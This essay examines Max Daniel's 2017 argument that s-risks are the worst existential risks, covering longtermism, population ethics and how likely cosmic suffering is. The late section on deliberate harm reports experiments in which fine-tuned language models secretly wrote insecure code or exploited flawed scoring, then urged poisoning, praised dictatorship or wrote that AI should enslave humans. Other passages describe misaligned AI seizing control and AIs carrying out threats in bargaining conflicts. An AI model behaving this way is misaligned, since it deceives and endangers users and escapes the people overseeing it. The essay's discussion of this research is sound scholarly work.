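# Max Daniel on longtermism, existential risk and s-risks

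## Who is Max Daniel, and did he appear on Hear This Idea?

Max Daniel is a researcher in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He is best known for a 2017 talk for the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), a research group later renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). In it he argued that people who care about the far future should also work to prevent futures full of suffering. This danger is usually called an s-risk, which means a risk of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far.

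The talk is part of a wider debate about longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Most longtermists have worried mainly about existential risks, which would end intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently ruin its prospects.

After FRI, Daniel joined the first cohort of the Research Scholars Programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The scholars worked on what FHI called macrostrategy, which its *Research Scholars Programme* page describes as working out which actions are particularly valuable for the long-term future and how to think about that question. According to FHI's undated announcement *Next steps for departing research scholars*, Daniel was one of the scholars who stayed at the institute after leaving the programme, in his case as Research Scholars Project Manager.

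FHI is relevant beyond Daniel's own career because much of the debate's vocabulary comes from its founder, the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He set it up in 2005, initially for three years, and it lasted 19. Its researchers came from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and other fields, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Final Report*. *the misfit prodigy*, an account of the institute on Bostrom's own site, reports that a short statement replaced FHI's website on 16 April 2024. The statement announced the closure and, giving the institute's side, referred to "increasing administrative headwinds" from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which had housed FHI.

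### The podcast

Max Daniel is not a guest on any episode of *Hear This Idea* in the podcast's feed as of April 2026. The hosts, Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti, started the podcast as Cambridge undergraduates and interview researchers in philosophy, the social sciences and effective altruism. The earliest items in the feed are dated 25 January 2020, though the EA Forum's entry on the podcast gives December 2019 as the launch date. In April 2026 the feed held 84 episodes, numbered without a gap, and six extras. The latest episode was an interview with the economist Dean Spears from November 2025. The guest with the most similar name is Marcus Daniell, a tennis player from New Zealand who founded a charity for athletes. The feed would not show an interview that the hosts withdrew or never released, but Daniel's views are on record in his own talk and writings.

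Several early episodes do cover his subjects. In September 2020 the hosts spoke to S. J. Beard, a philosopher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, about how Derek Parfit's work on future generations helped start the study of existential risk. They also asked how to estimate the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe, and what it would take for climate change to cause civilisation to collapse.

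Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, appeared on Hear This Idea in March 2021 to explain why the idea of human extinction is so recent. Moynihan argues that for most of Western history, thinkers assumed that value could not be lost from the universe. The religious apocalypse was a different idea, because it happens for a reason and some conscious life usually survives, whereas extinction has no such meaning and the universe continues without us. People could take the possibility of extinction seriously only after they accepted that fossils were the remains of vanished species.

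A week later Moorhouse and Righetti released a discussion of longtermism with Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani, who host the podcast *Increments*. The four tried to find out where they disagreed and why. Moorhouse and Righetti described the discussion as less polished than their interviews.

### The basic case for longtermism

The argument is that future people count morally, that there may be very many of them, and that people alive today can affect how their lives go or whether they exist at all.

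The claim that future people count sounds almost too obvious to argue for. If someone carelessly buries poison and a child digs it up in two hundred years, the child's illness is as bad as it would be today. But the claim can mean either that the people who will exist matter as much as we do, or that it would be good for more people to exist, so that a happy life nobody gets to live is a loss. Someone can accept the first and reject the second. Parfit discussed a principle that tends to support doing so, the person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On this view, it is hard to count the absence of people who never exist as a harm, because there is nobody it is worse for.

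The difference matters a great deal for what a longtermist should do. If the worry is that our descendants will live badly, the weaker claim supports much of the case for acting, but not all of it, because large policies also change who gets born. If the worry is that there will be no descendants, either empty centuries are a loss in themselves or the case needs other grounds. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, the write-up of that interview, offers some. Extinction would cut short billions of present lives, many of them in pain. It would also betray earlier generations, who trusted later ones to carry on their work.

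The claim about numbers rests on a rough calculation by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, which the same write-up reproduces. Suppose humanity has at least a 1% chance of surviving for another billion years. Suppose that, if it does, it has at least a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion years, presumably by settling space. The expected length of the future is then at least

0.01 × 0.01 × 100 trillion years = 10 billion years.

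If we also assume that ten billion people are alive at any one time and that each lives for a century, a billion billion people would live over ten billion years.

The figure is sensitive to its inputs, which nobody has measured. If each 1% were 0.1%, the answer would fall a hundredfold, to 100 million years. That is still an enormous stretch of time, so readers can doubt the exact numbers a good deal and still accept the conclusion. But they also have to accept the method. All ten billion years come from a single scenario with a chance of one in ten thousand, and anyone unwilling to give so small a chance so much weight will reject the argument.

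Can we affect any of this? We can plainly make later lives worse, by using up resources or by damaging the environment in ways that are hard to reverse. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* adds that future people depend on us in a starker way, for their existence. It reproduces the estimates that Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, gave in his book *The Precipice* for the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years:

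| Source of catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| All natural risks together | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | about 1 in 10 |
| Total | about 1 in 6 |

These figures are degrees of belief. Humanity has not died out before, so there are no past cases to estimate them from, and another careful person could arrive at quite different numbers. The comparison between rows is more interesting than any single row. On Ord's figures, people create more than a thousand times as much risk as nature does. If that is even roughly right, most of the danger comes from things people do and could do differently.

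It does not follow that a particular donation or research project would lower the risk. The Beard write-up recommends spending more on existential risks only "as long as doing so reliably decreases those risks", and much of the practical difficulty is in meeting that condition.

### What counts as an existential risk

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition comes from his paper *Existential risks: analyzing human extinction scenarios and related hazards*, which the Future of Humanity Institute dates to 2002.

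Besides extinction, the definition covers outcomes in which humanity survives but never recovers, for example under a dystopian political order that nobody can overturn, or after a forced return to life before civilisation. Because the definition says "permanently", a war that destroyed every city on Earth would be horrific but not an existential catastrophe, provided the survivors could rebuild. "Earth-originating intelligent life" is also broader than "humanity". If another intelligent successor replaced our species and flourished, that would not obviously be a catastrophe under Bostrom's wording. Ord's simpler version, on which existential risks threaten "humanity's long-term potential", leaves more room to argue.

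Parfit had given the classic reason for treating such risks as a separate category in his book *Reasons and Persons*. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is best and total destruction is worst, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought so even though the 99% war kills 99 times as many people as the remaining 1%. Those survivors could eventually rebuild, whereas killing everyone would also end humanity's future, and that loss accounts for nearly all the badness of total destruction.

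That reasoning needs two assumptions. The survivors must be able to recover, and the future they would have built must be worth having.

### A longer future and a better one

People can improve the long-term future by making it more likely that humanity has one, such as by working to prevent extinction. They can also try to make that future better if it comes, such as by trying to keep a tyranny from becoming permanent. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers both kinds of work.

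Suppose humanity has a chance *p* of getting through the coming century with its potential intact, and the future that follows has value *V*. If a catastrophe counts as zero, the expected value is *p* × *V*. On Ord's figures, *p* is five in six, so eliminating every existential risk this century would raise the expected value from 5/6 of *V* to *V*, a gain of a fifth. Making the surviving future a fifth better while leaving the risks unchanged would produce the same gain, so neither approach starts with an advantage. Nobody knows how to do either, and the choice between them depends on whether *p* or *V* is easier to increase.

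*V* presents its own difficulty, because it is not clear how to trade the size of a future against how good it is. Beard's interview covers the best-known puzzle about this trade-off. It starts with 1,000 people whose lives all score 100 for quality. Adding another 1,000 people at 95 seems an improvement, since the newcomers have very good lives and nobody loses anything. Changing the scores so that all 2,000 people are at 98 seems better again. The first group loses 2 points each and the second gains 3, so the total is higher and the shares are equal. The resulting population is twice the size of the original, but everyone is slightly worse off than the original people were.

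Repeating this often enough leads to a huge population whose lives are barely worth living. If each step was an improvement, this last world must be better than the one with 1,000 thriving people. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

Judging a world by its average quality of life avoids the conclusion, but it has an awful implication. If a world contains one person in unbearable agony, adding a billion people whose agony is very slightly milder raises the average, so on this view it improves the world. Beard says of the available theories that "they're all terrible". Longtermists have to act without a settled theory, and this should bother them more the more their case depends on the number of future lives.

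The sum above also counted every catastrophe as zero. That is a natural value for an empty universe, but a future in which misery outweighs everything good should have a negative value. Prolonging such a future no longer improves it but makes it worse. The Hear This Idea write-up on Beard acknowledges that if the far future is likely to consist of lives not worth living, it may be best to avoid it.

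It then gives reasons for optimism. Over the past century democracy has spread, people have become happier, and child labour and child mortality have fallen steeply. New technology might greatly reduce suffering or even end it. These gains are real, but about a hundred years of trends in human lives is weak evidence about the next billion years. The trends are also mainly evidence about how the future will go on average. Even a future that is good on average can have some chance of going horribly wrong, and Daniel wanted longtermists to take that chance seriously.

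## What is an s-risk, and why did Daniel call it the worst existential risk?

Daniel made his case in 2017 at EA Global in Boston, a conference for effective altruists. His audience was new to the idea, so he opened with a story from the British television series *Black Mirror*. In the story, engineers can copy a human mind into a small egg-shaped computer. A man called Matt has the job of getting these copies to run their owners' homes as virtual butlers. When one of them, Greta, refuses, Matt speeds up time inside the device so that she goes through months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds.

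Daniel (2017) remarks in *S-risks*, the written version of the talk, that this story "wasn't an s-risk". Greta is one mind, and her months of misery are nowhere near cosmic in scale. Daniel says in *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, the transcript of the talk, that for the story to be an s-risk, Greta's confinement would have to last for the rest of her life and a large population of uploads across the universe would have to share it.

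He used the story to make two other points. One concerns artificial sentience, the capacity of a non-biological system to have experiences, including suffering. The other is that people can cause terrible suffering without wanting it. Matt makes Greta miserable because it is a quick way to get an obedient butler, not because he values her misery for its own sake.

### The map of scope and severity

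Daniel defined s-risks using Bostrom's map of risks. Bostrom's 2013 article *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* sorts risks by scope and severity. Scope is how many individuals a bad outcome affects, from one person up to all or almost all future generations ("pan-generational"). Severity is how bad the outcome is for each of them. Losing a hair is imperceptible, having your car stolen is endurable, and dying in a car crash is "crushing", Bostrom's word for death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life.

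Existential risks sit in the top right corner, where the scope is at least pan-generational and the severity at least crushing. Bostrom also added, in brackets, one more category at the far end of each axis, "cosmic" for scope and "hellish" for severity, and s-risks fall into both.

Daniel compared the car crash with being tortured for the rest of your life to show that something can be worse than crushing. Both happen to one person, but death only takes good things away, while torture adds something bad. His real-life example was factory farming. He said we commonly think the life of a hen in a battery cage is so bad that it would be better not to bring her into existence. The number of victims is also enormous. According to DiGiovanni's 2023 *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, on CLR's website, the meat industry was killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020.

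Human extinction has a larger scope still, because it affects every later generation, but it leaves nobody in agony. An s-risk combines the severity of factory farming with a scope beyond that of extinction. In Bostrom's terms, the five cases look like this:

| Case | Scope | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal car crash | Personal | Crushing |
| Lifelong torture | Personal | Hellish |
| Factory farming | Roughly global | Hellish |
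| Human extinction | Pan-generational | Crushing |
| S-risk | Cosmic | Hellish |

The entry for factory farming is approximate because Bostrom defined scope by human populations.

The map assumes that some lives are worse than no life. A questioner in Boston challenged this, asking whether a being might prefer to go on existing even if its experiences were mostly bad. Daniel answered that there are often practical reasons to respect such a preference, but he found it implausible that no amount of suffering could be worse than non-existence. He asked whether people would rather have an hour of sleep or an hour of torture. Sleep differs from never existing because a sleeper wakes up, but the example shows that having no experience can be better than having a dreadful one, which is most of what the map assumes.

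It is even easier to argue that s-risks are pan-generational than that extinction is. Anyone with a person-affecting view will dispute the claim about extinction, because the future generations would never exist, but the victims of an s-risk would exist and suffer.

Daniel called s-risks the worst existential risks because he defined them as the risks with the largest possible scope and severity. The claim is true by definition, just as megafloods would be the worst floods if a megaflood were defined as the largest flood possible. A town deciding whether to build a wall would still need to know how likely a megaflood was. Bostrom treats probability as a third dimension of risk, which his two-dimensional map leaves out, and Daniel was clear that s-risks need not be the most probable risks.

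Daniel's formal definition is also looser than "largest possible" suggests, since it only requires suffering on a cosmic scale, far beyond what has occurred on Earth so far. An outcome could meet that definition while being far from the worst possible, and it might even be quite a good future.

### Two definitions of an s-risk

Suppose our descendants settle a million planets and run them so well that nearly everyone is happy and each planet, over its whole history, contains only a tenth of the suffering that Earth has had so far. The total suffering would still be 100,000 times Earth's. Under the definition Daniel gave in the talk, this civilisation could count as an s-risk simply because it is big.

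The published page now opens with a different definition, which requires the suffering to be "significant relative to expected future suffering". The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016, last edited in 2019) uses the same wording. Expected suffering is the average across all possible futures, weighted by their probability. It includes only suffering that we or our successors might be able to influence, so suffering in galaxies that nobody can ever reach doesn't raise the threshold for what counts as significant.

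To see the difference, call the suffering in the million-planet civilisation one unit, and suppose that this future has a 99% chance of coming about. The other 1% is a nightmare with 10,000 units. The expected suffering is then

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10,000 ≈ 101 units.

The happy civilisation's one unit is about 1% of the expected amount, so it hardly seems significant, while the nightmare contains about a hundred times the expected amount and clearly qualifies. Under the newer definition, s-risks are therefore only the events that someone trying to reduce suffering would most want to prevent.

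A mostly happy future can still contain an s-risk, because the definition doesn't compare suffering with happiness. An essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already has 10³⁵ happy ones. The essay counts this as an s-risk, even though there is only one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones.

Oddly, the newer definition's threshold also changes with our forecasts. If the nightmare became 50% likely, expected suffering would rise to about 5,000 units, and the nightmare would contain only twice the expected amount. It would stand out less even though it was just as bad and fifty times as likely. Comparing the future with Earth's past avoids this problem because past suffering doesn't depend on our forecasts.

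Both kinds of definition are still in use. DiGiovanni uses the one based on expected suffering. The EA Forum post *Question about terminology for lesser X-risks and S-risks* notes that the Center for Reducing Suffering, another research group in this field, refers to an "astronomical" amount of suffering. The choice makes little difference for Daniel's main examples, because a universe full of Gretas would qualify under both definitions.

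### Is every s-risk an existential risk?

In the talk, Daniel presented s-risks as a subclass of existential risks. The written version, in a passage revised in June 2019, allows for exceptions. An outcome in which intelligent life survives is an existential catastrophe only if it drastically curtails that life's potential. If reaching that full potential would itself involve suffering on an astronomical scale, there could be an s-risk that is not an existential risk.

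Daniel asks readers to think of a universe in which a quarter is full of suffering and three quarters are full of happiness. Is that a success with a terrible flaw, or a catastrophe? The answer depends on how much suffering matters compared with happiness. A simple formula, which is an illustration and not Daniel's own, makes this easier to see. If suffering weighs *w* times as much as the same amount of happiness, the total value is

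0.75 − 0.25*w*.

If happiness and suffering count equally, *w* is 1 and the total is 0.5, so this universe is much better than an empty one, which scores zero. At *w* = 3 the total is zero. At *w* = 10 it is −1.75, and an empty universe would be better. The break-even value of *w* is the ratio of happiness to suffering. In the example with 10³⁵ happy beings, it would be ten billion if the happy and unhappy lives are equally intense.

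Agreeing on a value for *w* would not quite settle whether this is an existential catastrophe. A universe with happiness in all four quarters would score 1, so someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally thinks the mixed universe has lost half of what was possible. People can disagree about whether losing half is "drastic".

They should agree that the suffering is worth preventing. If the bad quarter were empty instead, the total would rise to 0.75, which is an improvement for any positive *w*. Daniel makes the same point without the arithmetic, saying that preventing the suffering would be valuable on plausible moral views, though they may differ on how important it is.

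### Suffering-focused ethics

The written talk describes FRI as committed to suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give special weight to preventing suffering.

The milder views in this family require a lot of good to outweigh a little suffering. DiGiovanni imagines two people considering an act that would cause one extra case of kidney stones and a thousand extra experiences of falling in love. One of them finds this acceptable and the other doesn't, so the second person's ethics is more suffering-focused. The example compares two people because there is no agreed unit for measuring kidney stones against love, and so no neutral point at which a view starts to count as suffering-focused.

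Stronger views give some suffering "lexical" priority, so no amount of happiness can make up for it. The name comes from dictionary order, in which the second letters of two words matter only if the first letters are the same. No finite *w* can represent such a view. If the suffering in Daniel's mixed universe has this priority, that universe is worse than an empty one, even if the suffering takes up only a millionth of the space.

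A related view, the Asymmetry, holds that creating a miserable life is bad, while creating a happy one is at best neutral. Someone who accepts it can still care a great deal about making existing people happier. But if everyone in the mixed universe is newly created, the happy three quarters add nothing to its value and the miserable quarter reduces it.

Lexical priority leads to conclusions that many people find absurd. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread with Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering, a reader describes the view that even almost endless days of extreme happiness could not outweigh one day of drowning in lava. Some people apparently said the same of a one-in-a-googol chance of a single minute in lava (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). The reader found such views "extremely strange". Every ordinary day carries a far greater chance of agony than one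 in a googol, so on this view no pleasure could justify going outside. The view also implies that a paradise in which one person suffers horribly for a day would be worse than no world at all.

Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) includes a reply to this objection titled "Comparing repugnant conclusions", and comparison is a good way to answer it. If we reject lexical priority and set *w* at a million, which is already extreme, a world where a billion people endure lifelong torture is good overall as long as slightly more than a million billion other people are equally happy. The tortured people get nothing in return, since all the happiness goes to others. Anyone who counts the small hell in paradise against lexical priority should also count this larger hell against rejecting it.

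That reply succeeds in showing that both positions have ugly implications, but it gives no positive reason to believe in lexical priority. A better defence of suffering-focused ethics is that most of it doesn't depend on lexical priority. If *w* is a million, about 2,700 years of equally intense happiness outweigh a day in lava, so the milder views escape the objection. They can still rank Daniel's mixed universe below an empty one, because any *w* above 3 is enough.

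People who are unsure about this may still have a moral reason to work on s-risks. DiGiovanni argues that severe suffering is worth preventing under most moral views, while the views differ on what is positively good, so preventing such suffering is a relatively safe choice for someone who doesn't know which view is right. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, another EA Forum post, similarly argues that people can value this work because of its consequences, or out of duty or virtue, without being particularly focused on suffering. These arguments don't answer the objection about lava, but they mean a person can care about s-risks without having an answer to it.

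Daniel told his Boston audience that a person's values could give them substantial or even decisive reasons to focus on s-risks, but he did not try to convert the audience to suffering-focused ethics. He spent much of the rest of the talk on whether s-risks are likely enough to worry about.

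## How likely are s-risks, and does Daniel's argument hold?

Daniel told his Boston audience that s-risks are "not much more unlikely than AI-related extinction risk", the risk that a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) wipes out humanity. Many effective altruists already took that risk seriously. If Daniel was right, they couldn't dismiss s-risks as science fiction without also dismissing extinction from AI.

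He based the claim on two technologies, artificial sentience and superintelligent AI. Artificial sentience would make it possible to create enormous numbers of suffering minds. Superintelligent AI could make much else possible, including space settlement, which would allow the suffering to reach a cosmic scale. He said little about superintelligence because effective altruists had already discussed it at length, so most of his case for the premises concerns artificial sentience.

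### Can machines suffer?

Daniel says that few contemporary views in the philosophy of mind rule out artificial sentience in principle. When a questioner asked why we should care about an uploaded brain, he offered a thought experiment in which one of your neurons is replaced with a chip that does the same job. You would presumably feel as much as before. If the other neurons are then replaced one at a time, you end up with a brain made entirely of silicon, and it is hard to name the replacement at which your feelings stopped mattering.

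This is suggestive, but small steps can add up, just as people go bald even though no single hair makes the difference. The thought experiment also applies only to a machine that copies a brain neuron by neuron. That suited Daniel, who saw such copying (whole brain emulation) as a concrete path to artificial sentience and noted that researchers had drawn up a roadmap for it. The thought experiment is much weaker evidence about language models, which aren't copies of brains.

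Language models are now the more pressing case. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 researchers, forecasters and other specialists about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely type to have this capacity in principle, but expected the first digital minds to come from machine learning. Their median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible, 20% that one exists by 2030 and 65% by 2100.

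The sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important, as Caviola and Saad warn. But the AI researchers surveyed for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) gave a similar long-run answer. Their median estimate of the probability that AI systems have subjective experience was 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. The mean for 2024 was about 12%, so some already thought it quite likely. These are opinions about something nobody knows how to measure, and expertise in AI may not help much with the philosophical side of the question.

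Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) tried to assess the evidence more systematically in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*. They used 13 perspectives on consciousness, some of them scientific theories and others informal, such as the idea that a system is conscious if it seems like a person when you interact with it. They also listed 206 properties that might bear on the question, from being made of carbon-based molecules to having a model of oneself, and asked experts how likely a given system was to have each of the less obvious ones. For each perspective, the model starts with a prior probability that the system is conscious and updates it on these judgements. It then averages the results, weighting each perspective by how plausible experts find it.

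The evidence was against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively. It was much weaker than the evidence against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and some perspectives supported consciousness in the language models. The result for chickens was strongly in favour of consciousness, so the model doesn't simply give high scores to anything that can talk. Shiller and colleagues urge particular caution about the probabilities themselves. An average also hides the main disagreement, which is whether consciousness requires biology. If it does, no improvement in language models will make them conscious, but if it only requires the right kind of information processing, they could become conscious soon.

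*Discovering Machine Correlates of Consciousness* (2026) reports weak evidence of consciousness in Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and much stronger evidence in the later Llama 3.1. It takes no position on whether machines can be conscious. Anyone who thinks they can't will read the findings as evidence of better imitation.

Daniel's premise looks at least as good as it did in 2017. But an s-risk requires a great many machines that actually suffer, and a machine capable of suffering could still have a pleasant life. The median estimate among Caviola and Saad's respondents was that, within five years of the first digital mind, such minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. The respondents disagreed about whether those minds would fare well or badly overall, but leaned slightly towards well.

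### Absurdity and Pascal's wager

Daniel expected people to find it absurd to worry about suffering across the universe when we can't even send humans to Mars. He admitted that he had first reacted the same way. But he argued that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, so their gut feeling tends to underestimate the probability of unprecedented events.

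That is a good reason to distrust the gut feeling, but it doesn't give us a better estimate, since many things that have never happened never will. The bias can also make an event seem too likely, because a vivid story makes the event easier to imagine, and Daniel had just told his audience such a story about Greta.

In the written version of his talk, Daniel asks readers to remember one thing about the probability of s-risks: "This is not Pascal's wager!" Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century mathematician and philosopher, considered the argument that hell is so bad that we should obey religious commands however unlikely God is to exist. Daniel objects that this hell comes from an arbitrarily chosen collection of ancient books, and that nobody can show it is more probable than a rival hell, such as one for people who obey those commands. Worries about s-risks are instead based on scientific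 theories and general knowledge of the world, which we can use to estimate how the future might go.

He is right about this difference. But Pascal's wager also bothers people because a big enough stake can outweigh any probability, however small. Reasoning from evidence escapes that objection only if it shows that the probability isn't tiny, and Daniel claims only that such reasoning "could in principle" justify that conclusion. In the 2023 guide for CLR, DiGiovanni notes that on some theories of rational choice we should ignore very small probabilities of very bad outcomes. DiGiovanni grants that nobody has made a case for s-risks being highly probable, and argues only that they might not be improbable enough for those theories to dismiss. The objection would apply to a chance of one in a trillion but not to one in a thousand, since people routinely insure themselves against less likely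 things than that.

### Suffering without malice

Vast suffering is also a very specific outcome, but Daniel thought s-risks could arise by accident or through conflict, without anybody aiming for them. He thought we were very unlikely to build an AI that pursues suffering for its own sake, and that evil intent made up only a "tiny part" of the danger.

One kind of accident would be to create huge numbers of machines that, like animals, can suffer but can't tell us. We might never notice their suffering. Language models now raise almost the opposite problem, since they can talk fluently about pain whether or not they feel any. Shiller and colleagues point out that models can imitate human-like characters, so their behaviour may need a very different explanation from the same behaviour in a person. We might therefore disbelieve a machine that truthfully said it was suffering.

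Another kind of accident starts with a superintelligent AI whose goal has nothing to do with suffering. The usual example is making as many paperclips as possible. Such an AI might run simulations that contain sentient beings, to improve production or to work out whether aliens are likely to interfere. It might also create sentient worker programs that learn from suffering, much as people learn not to touch a hot plate.

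A questioner in Boston asked Daniel, roughly, why the workers would have to suffer when they could feel nothing. He pointed to machine learning, in which systems learn by trial and error from signals about how well they are doing. He doubted that these signals cause much suffering today, but worried that the same design might persist in systems with richer experiences. But pain may just be a crude mechanism that evolved to guide animals' behavior, and a well-designed agent might calculate what to avoid without feeling anything.

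DiGiovanni thinks it is unclear how feasible it would be to design digital workers that suffer little or not at all. If it is very easy, this kind of s-risk is unlikely by default, but if it is hard, some powerful agents may not bother.

Daniel's remaining route is conflict between agents who all dislike suffering but cause it to gain an advantage, as countries at war often do. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), explains how even capable bargainers could end up in such a conflict. Suppose two AIs want the same resource, and each can bind a successor to demand 60% of it. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before either sees that the other has done the same. Their demands then total 120%. If they have backed these demands with threats to harm beings the other cares about, they may carry out those threats although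 neither wanted to.

Such intelligent agents ought to foresee this and make a deal. *CLR's work on multi-agent systems* argues that intelligence may not be enough, but admits that "some very smart people disagree" and assumes that the danger is high enough to deserve attention. DiGiovanni goes further, conceding that advanced AIs will probably adopt arrangements that make conflict less costly, such as honouring the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The remaining worry is that they, or the humans supervising them, will rule out such arrangements by mistake.

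In an online discussion of the talk, one commenter objected that the first superintelligence would probably take control of everything and have no rival to fight. Another replied that humans are superintelligent compared with chimpanzees and still don't live under a single ruler. The analogy is imperfect because human groups have rivals of roughly equal intelligence, while an AI with a long enough lead might have none.

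### Was Daniel right to set evil intent aside?

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now pays much more attention to deliberate harm than Daniel did. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* (2026) gives the deliberate creation of suffering as the group's main concern. The agenda covers threats made in a conflict, as well as spite, sadism and a desire to punish where there is no conflict.

Experiments on language models make such motives seem less far-fetched than they did in 2017. The Center on Long-Term Risk summarises several on its *Research* page. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and wrote that AI should enslave humans. In some cases, as many as half of their responses were misaligned. Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models to exploit flaws in the scoring of harmless tasks,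 such as writing poetry. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained only to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture, and it gave misaligned answers about 16% of the time.

So a model can develop harmful traits that nobody wanted, a possibility Daniel didn't address in his reply. But Betley and colleagues also found that their models behaved inconsistently and sometimes acted normally. A chatbot that recommends poison is very different from an agent with a stable wish to cause suffering and the power to act on it.

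S-risks could also come from what DiGiovanni calls a "near miss", in which developers almost succeed in teaching an AI to reduce suffering. Most goals an AI might have don't concern suffering, but this AI's goals would, so a small error could make it try to increase suffering instead. OpenAI once had a low-stakes version of this, when a bug led a language model to maximise the outputs that people rated poorly.

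Some readers of the talk took this kind of story as a reason to doubt s-risks. They argued that if s-risks require developers to get most of the way to a safe AI and then take a wrong turn, extinction looks far more plausible. The best reply they received was that an agent needs a detailed understanding of human values only to *maximise* human suffering. It could cause a huge amount of suffering just by keeping a huge number of people in bad conditions and stopping them from leaving.

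### From possible to probable

Daniel argued that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction from AI, because s-risks require no technology beyond what people worried about AI already discuss. The premise is fair, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because two outcomes can require the same technology and still differ greatly in likelihood. The same plane can land safely or crash, for example, but crashes are much rarer.

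In his talk as delivered, Daniel acknowledged that "few additional assumptions" are needed. Those assumptions could make a big difference. A paperclip-making AI might kill us simply to use the matter we are made of. To bring about an s-risk as well, it must have a use for detailed simulations or worker programs, and vast numbers of these must be sentient and suffer.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, in which a misaligned AI permanently takes control from humans, and suppose that 1% of such catastrophes bring cosmic suffering. The chance of an s-risk by this route is then

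0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

That makes the s-risk a hundred times less likely than the catastrophe. One reader in the online discussions guessed the same ratio between s-risks and existential risks in general, but the ratio depends heavily on probabilities that nobody can estimate well enough to reliably tell 30% from 60%. If each of the four further conditions has a 60% chance of holding given the ones before it, about 13% of catastrophes lead to cosmic suffering. At 30% each, fewer than 1% do.

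Several routes to s-risks don't require an AI catastrophe, so they add to the total probability. People in full control of their machines could unknowingly create minds that can't speak for themselves, or knowingly exploit digital workers because they don't care about them. A cruel dictator could use a perfectly obedient AI to cause suffering. AIs loyal to different humans could fight each other. DiGiovanni adds that settlers might spread wildlife to other planets, along with disease and predation, or find animals already suffering there and not help them.

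Suppose, again inventing the figure, that an s-risk also occurs in 1% of the futures without an AI catastrophe. Those futures have a 90% chance, so they add 0.9% and bring the total to 1%. On these numbers, most of the danger comes from futures in which AI never escapes human control, because those futures are more likely. But s-risks are still ten times less likely than an AI catastrophe. For s-risks to be half as likely as an AI catastrophe, more than 5% of the futures without one would have to end in cosmic suffering. A list of plausible routes isn't enough to show that this is true, though it could be.

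In CLR's own later guide, DiGiovanni is more cautious than Daniel was and grants that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. DiGiovanni mentions two general reasons to think s-risks are very improbable: we have no direct evidence of them, and most intelligent agents have incentives to pursue goals other than suffering. But better technology would let powerful agents cause far more suffering if they ever had a reason to. According to CLR's newer agenda, no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely.

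Daniel and DiGiovanni could both be right, because DiGiovanni's concession covers only the worst s-risks. By the talk's definition, a huge and mostly happy civilisation can count as an s-risk, and such outcomes may be fairly likely. But the more of these cases we include to raise the probability, the less s-risks resemble the universe full of Gretas that Daniel asked his audience to worry about.

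Daniel's fallback was that anyone who worries about extinction from AI but not about s-risks has the burden of proof. This is a reasonable challenge to someone who has never thought about the question. But that person can meet it by pointing to the extra conditions, and Daniel must then show that those conditions are likely to hold. His more modest statement, that s-risks are "far more than a mere conceptual possibility", is much easier to defend.

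## Should people who care about the far future work on s-risks?

If s-risks are the worst risks, it is tempting to conclude that preventing them is the best thing anyone can do. Daniel wrote this argument out in his talk so that he could reject it:

1. We do the most good by preventing the worst risks.
2. S-risks are the worst risks.
3. So we do the most good by preventing s-risks.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and Daniel had just defended the second, so he had to deny the first. The first premise is false because "worst" here covers only scope and severity. Anyone choosing between projects also needs to know how likely a risk is, how much a given amount of work would reduce it (its tractability), and how little work it receives relative to its importance (its neglectedness). An s-risk with no chance of happening could still rank as the worst on Daniel's map, but working on it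 would be a waste. These other factors matter on nearly any values, since even people who care only about suffering want their work to reduce it.

Daniel said "nearly" because the first premise could also express a value judgement, that we have a special reason to avert the worst possible outcomes whatever we expect to happen. He set this reading aside because he doubted that it could make the argument work by itself. His doubt seems right, since someone who accepts the special reason may still have to choose between two projects that target the same terrible outcome, and would surely pick the one more likely to work.

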